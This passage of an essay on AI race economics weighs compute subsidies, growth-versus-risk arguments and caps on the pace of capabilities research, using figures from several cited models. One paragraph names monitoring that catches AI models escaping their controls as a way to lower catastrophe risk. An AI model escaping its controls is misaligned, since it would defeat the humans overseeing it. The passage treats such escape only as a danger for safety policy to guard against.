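A rule that prevents failures also saves the compute that a developer would have spent on repeating work. For the developer, this is much like a fall in the price of compute, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Let α measure how quickly safety improves with compute, β how quickly performance does, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster change by a factor of

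c^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all compute improves the odds by 19% when θ is 0.5 but worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute therefore makes a race between identical developers safer only when θ is less than α/β, that is, when safety work can keep up with performance. Jensen and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does.

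They also consider what happens if only one developer gets cheaper compute. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer is free to be careful. Moderate subsidies are less reliable, even if they go to the more careful developer. A rival may take more risks to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added danger.

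This could be a problem for measures that a careful developer adopts alone, such as continuous monitoring. If these measures make that developer faster, a rival that falls behind may take more risks, as Fernández Domingos and Han concluded that participants did in their experiment. However, the rival can copy a monitoring method, which it can't do with a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims at many combinations of values rather than proving them, so their results show what could happen more than what is likely.

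### Whether more speed is good in itself

Offsetting matters less if, as some economists argue, faster progress makes a catastrophe less likely. Their case depends on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Goff (2025) explains. A state risk lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology, like the risk of nuclear war once countries have nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established.

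Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress reduces state risk because society spends less time at each level of technology. As an invented example, suppose society has to pass through ten levels, with a state risk of 1% a year throughout. Taking 20 years gives an 18% chance of catastrophe, and taking five years gives about 5%. If each of the ten inventions also carries a transition risk of 1%, those risks add up to almost 10% at either speed. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so growth makes the risk start to fall sooner.

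Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't support unlimited speed. If doubling the number of experiments a year more than doubles the annual danger, hurrying adds to the transition risk, according to a passage of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The safest speed is then finite, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high".

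*AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, applies this to AI and concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". It also describes a more cautious paper by the economist Charles Jones, who finds that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. Jones would accept more risk if AI helped people live longer.

Critics doubt that the argument fits AI. In comments on an earlier version, which appear in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that the argument treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Competing developers do not decide jointly. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thinks the argument probably fails if peak risk is very high, as it may be with AGI. The commenter would rather lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without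 slowing growth.

People who want to slow AI down, such as Amodei, assume that safety comes mainly from giving researchers time, so slower capabilities research would let them learn more before each dangerous stage. If safety instead comes mainly from wealth and technological progress, slowing everything down also delays the safeguards and leaves society exposed for longer.

In Gan's model, delay can help only under the assumption that safety researchers learn as time passes. For racing developers in the baseline, an extra month removes about 10.8% of the hazard through added safety knowledge and adds about 2.6% through longer exposure. Without that learning, only the added exposure would remain, so delay would do harm at every speed and developers wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

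The two sides may also be right about different policies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument is about speeding up all technologies together, whereas a limit on the research share slows capabilities research and lets safety research continue. Society could therefore benefit from faster technological progress in general while also benefiting from a slowdown in AI capabilities.

The timing of a slowdown matters too. Gan's calibration assumes that a month of safety research produces as much knowledge with early models as with later ones. If researchers learn much more from stronger models, slowing down early would achieve less than his figures suggest, and slowing down later would be better.

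### When a rule needs a limit on pace

If safety research needs time, a rule that speeds developers up has to make development safer by enough to make up for the lost time. In an earlier example, a rule halved the number of two-month failures and made a developer 8% faster. If all the developers in Gan's baseline progressed 8% faster with the same research share, his formulas imply that the takeoff period would end about 26 days sooner. If the rule changed nothing else, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 77%.

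To cancel that increase, the rule would have to make every stage of development about 5% less dangerous. The required cut is about the same if the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. It would be closer to 7% if developers raced harder in response and this offset 30% of the gain.

Monitoring that catches models escaping their controls could plausibly reduce the danger by that much, because such an escape might one day start a catastrophe. Incident reports could too, if they cover the same kind of failure. But stopping only the affected work, or giving reviewers a fixed deadline, mainly saves developers time. By themselves, those measures would slightly increase the danger in Gan's model.

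A rule that makes development both faster and safer may be enough by itself if the remaining danger is tolerable, as it may well be for ordinary break-ins by AI agents. A limit on pace would also be unnecessary, and possibly harmful, if safety researchers gained little from extra time. But if the danger is anywhere near Gan's baseline, better safety work alone leaves far more of it than a rule common to all developers would.

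A limit could at first keep developers from speeding up without making them slow down. In Gan's model, capping the research share at its existing 50% would preserve the full gain from better safety work. With a 25% safety share, the probability of catastrophe would be 46% instead of 54%. Developers might accept this cap more readily than the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, because they could keep their present speed.

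A fixed cap would still let progress accelerate as stoppages became rarer, because developers would get more done with the same share of compute. A regulator that wanted to hold the pace steady would have to lower the cap. In Gan's model, a cut from 50% to about 43% would cancel an 8% gain in effective speed. Developers could use the freed compute to serve customers or do more safety research, so they would still benefit from fewer failures.
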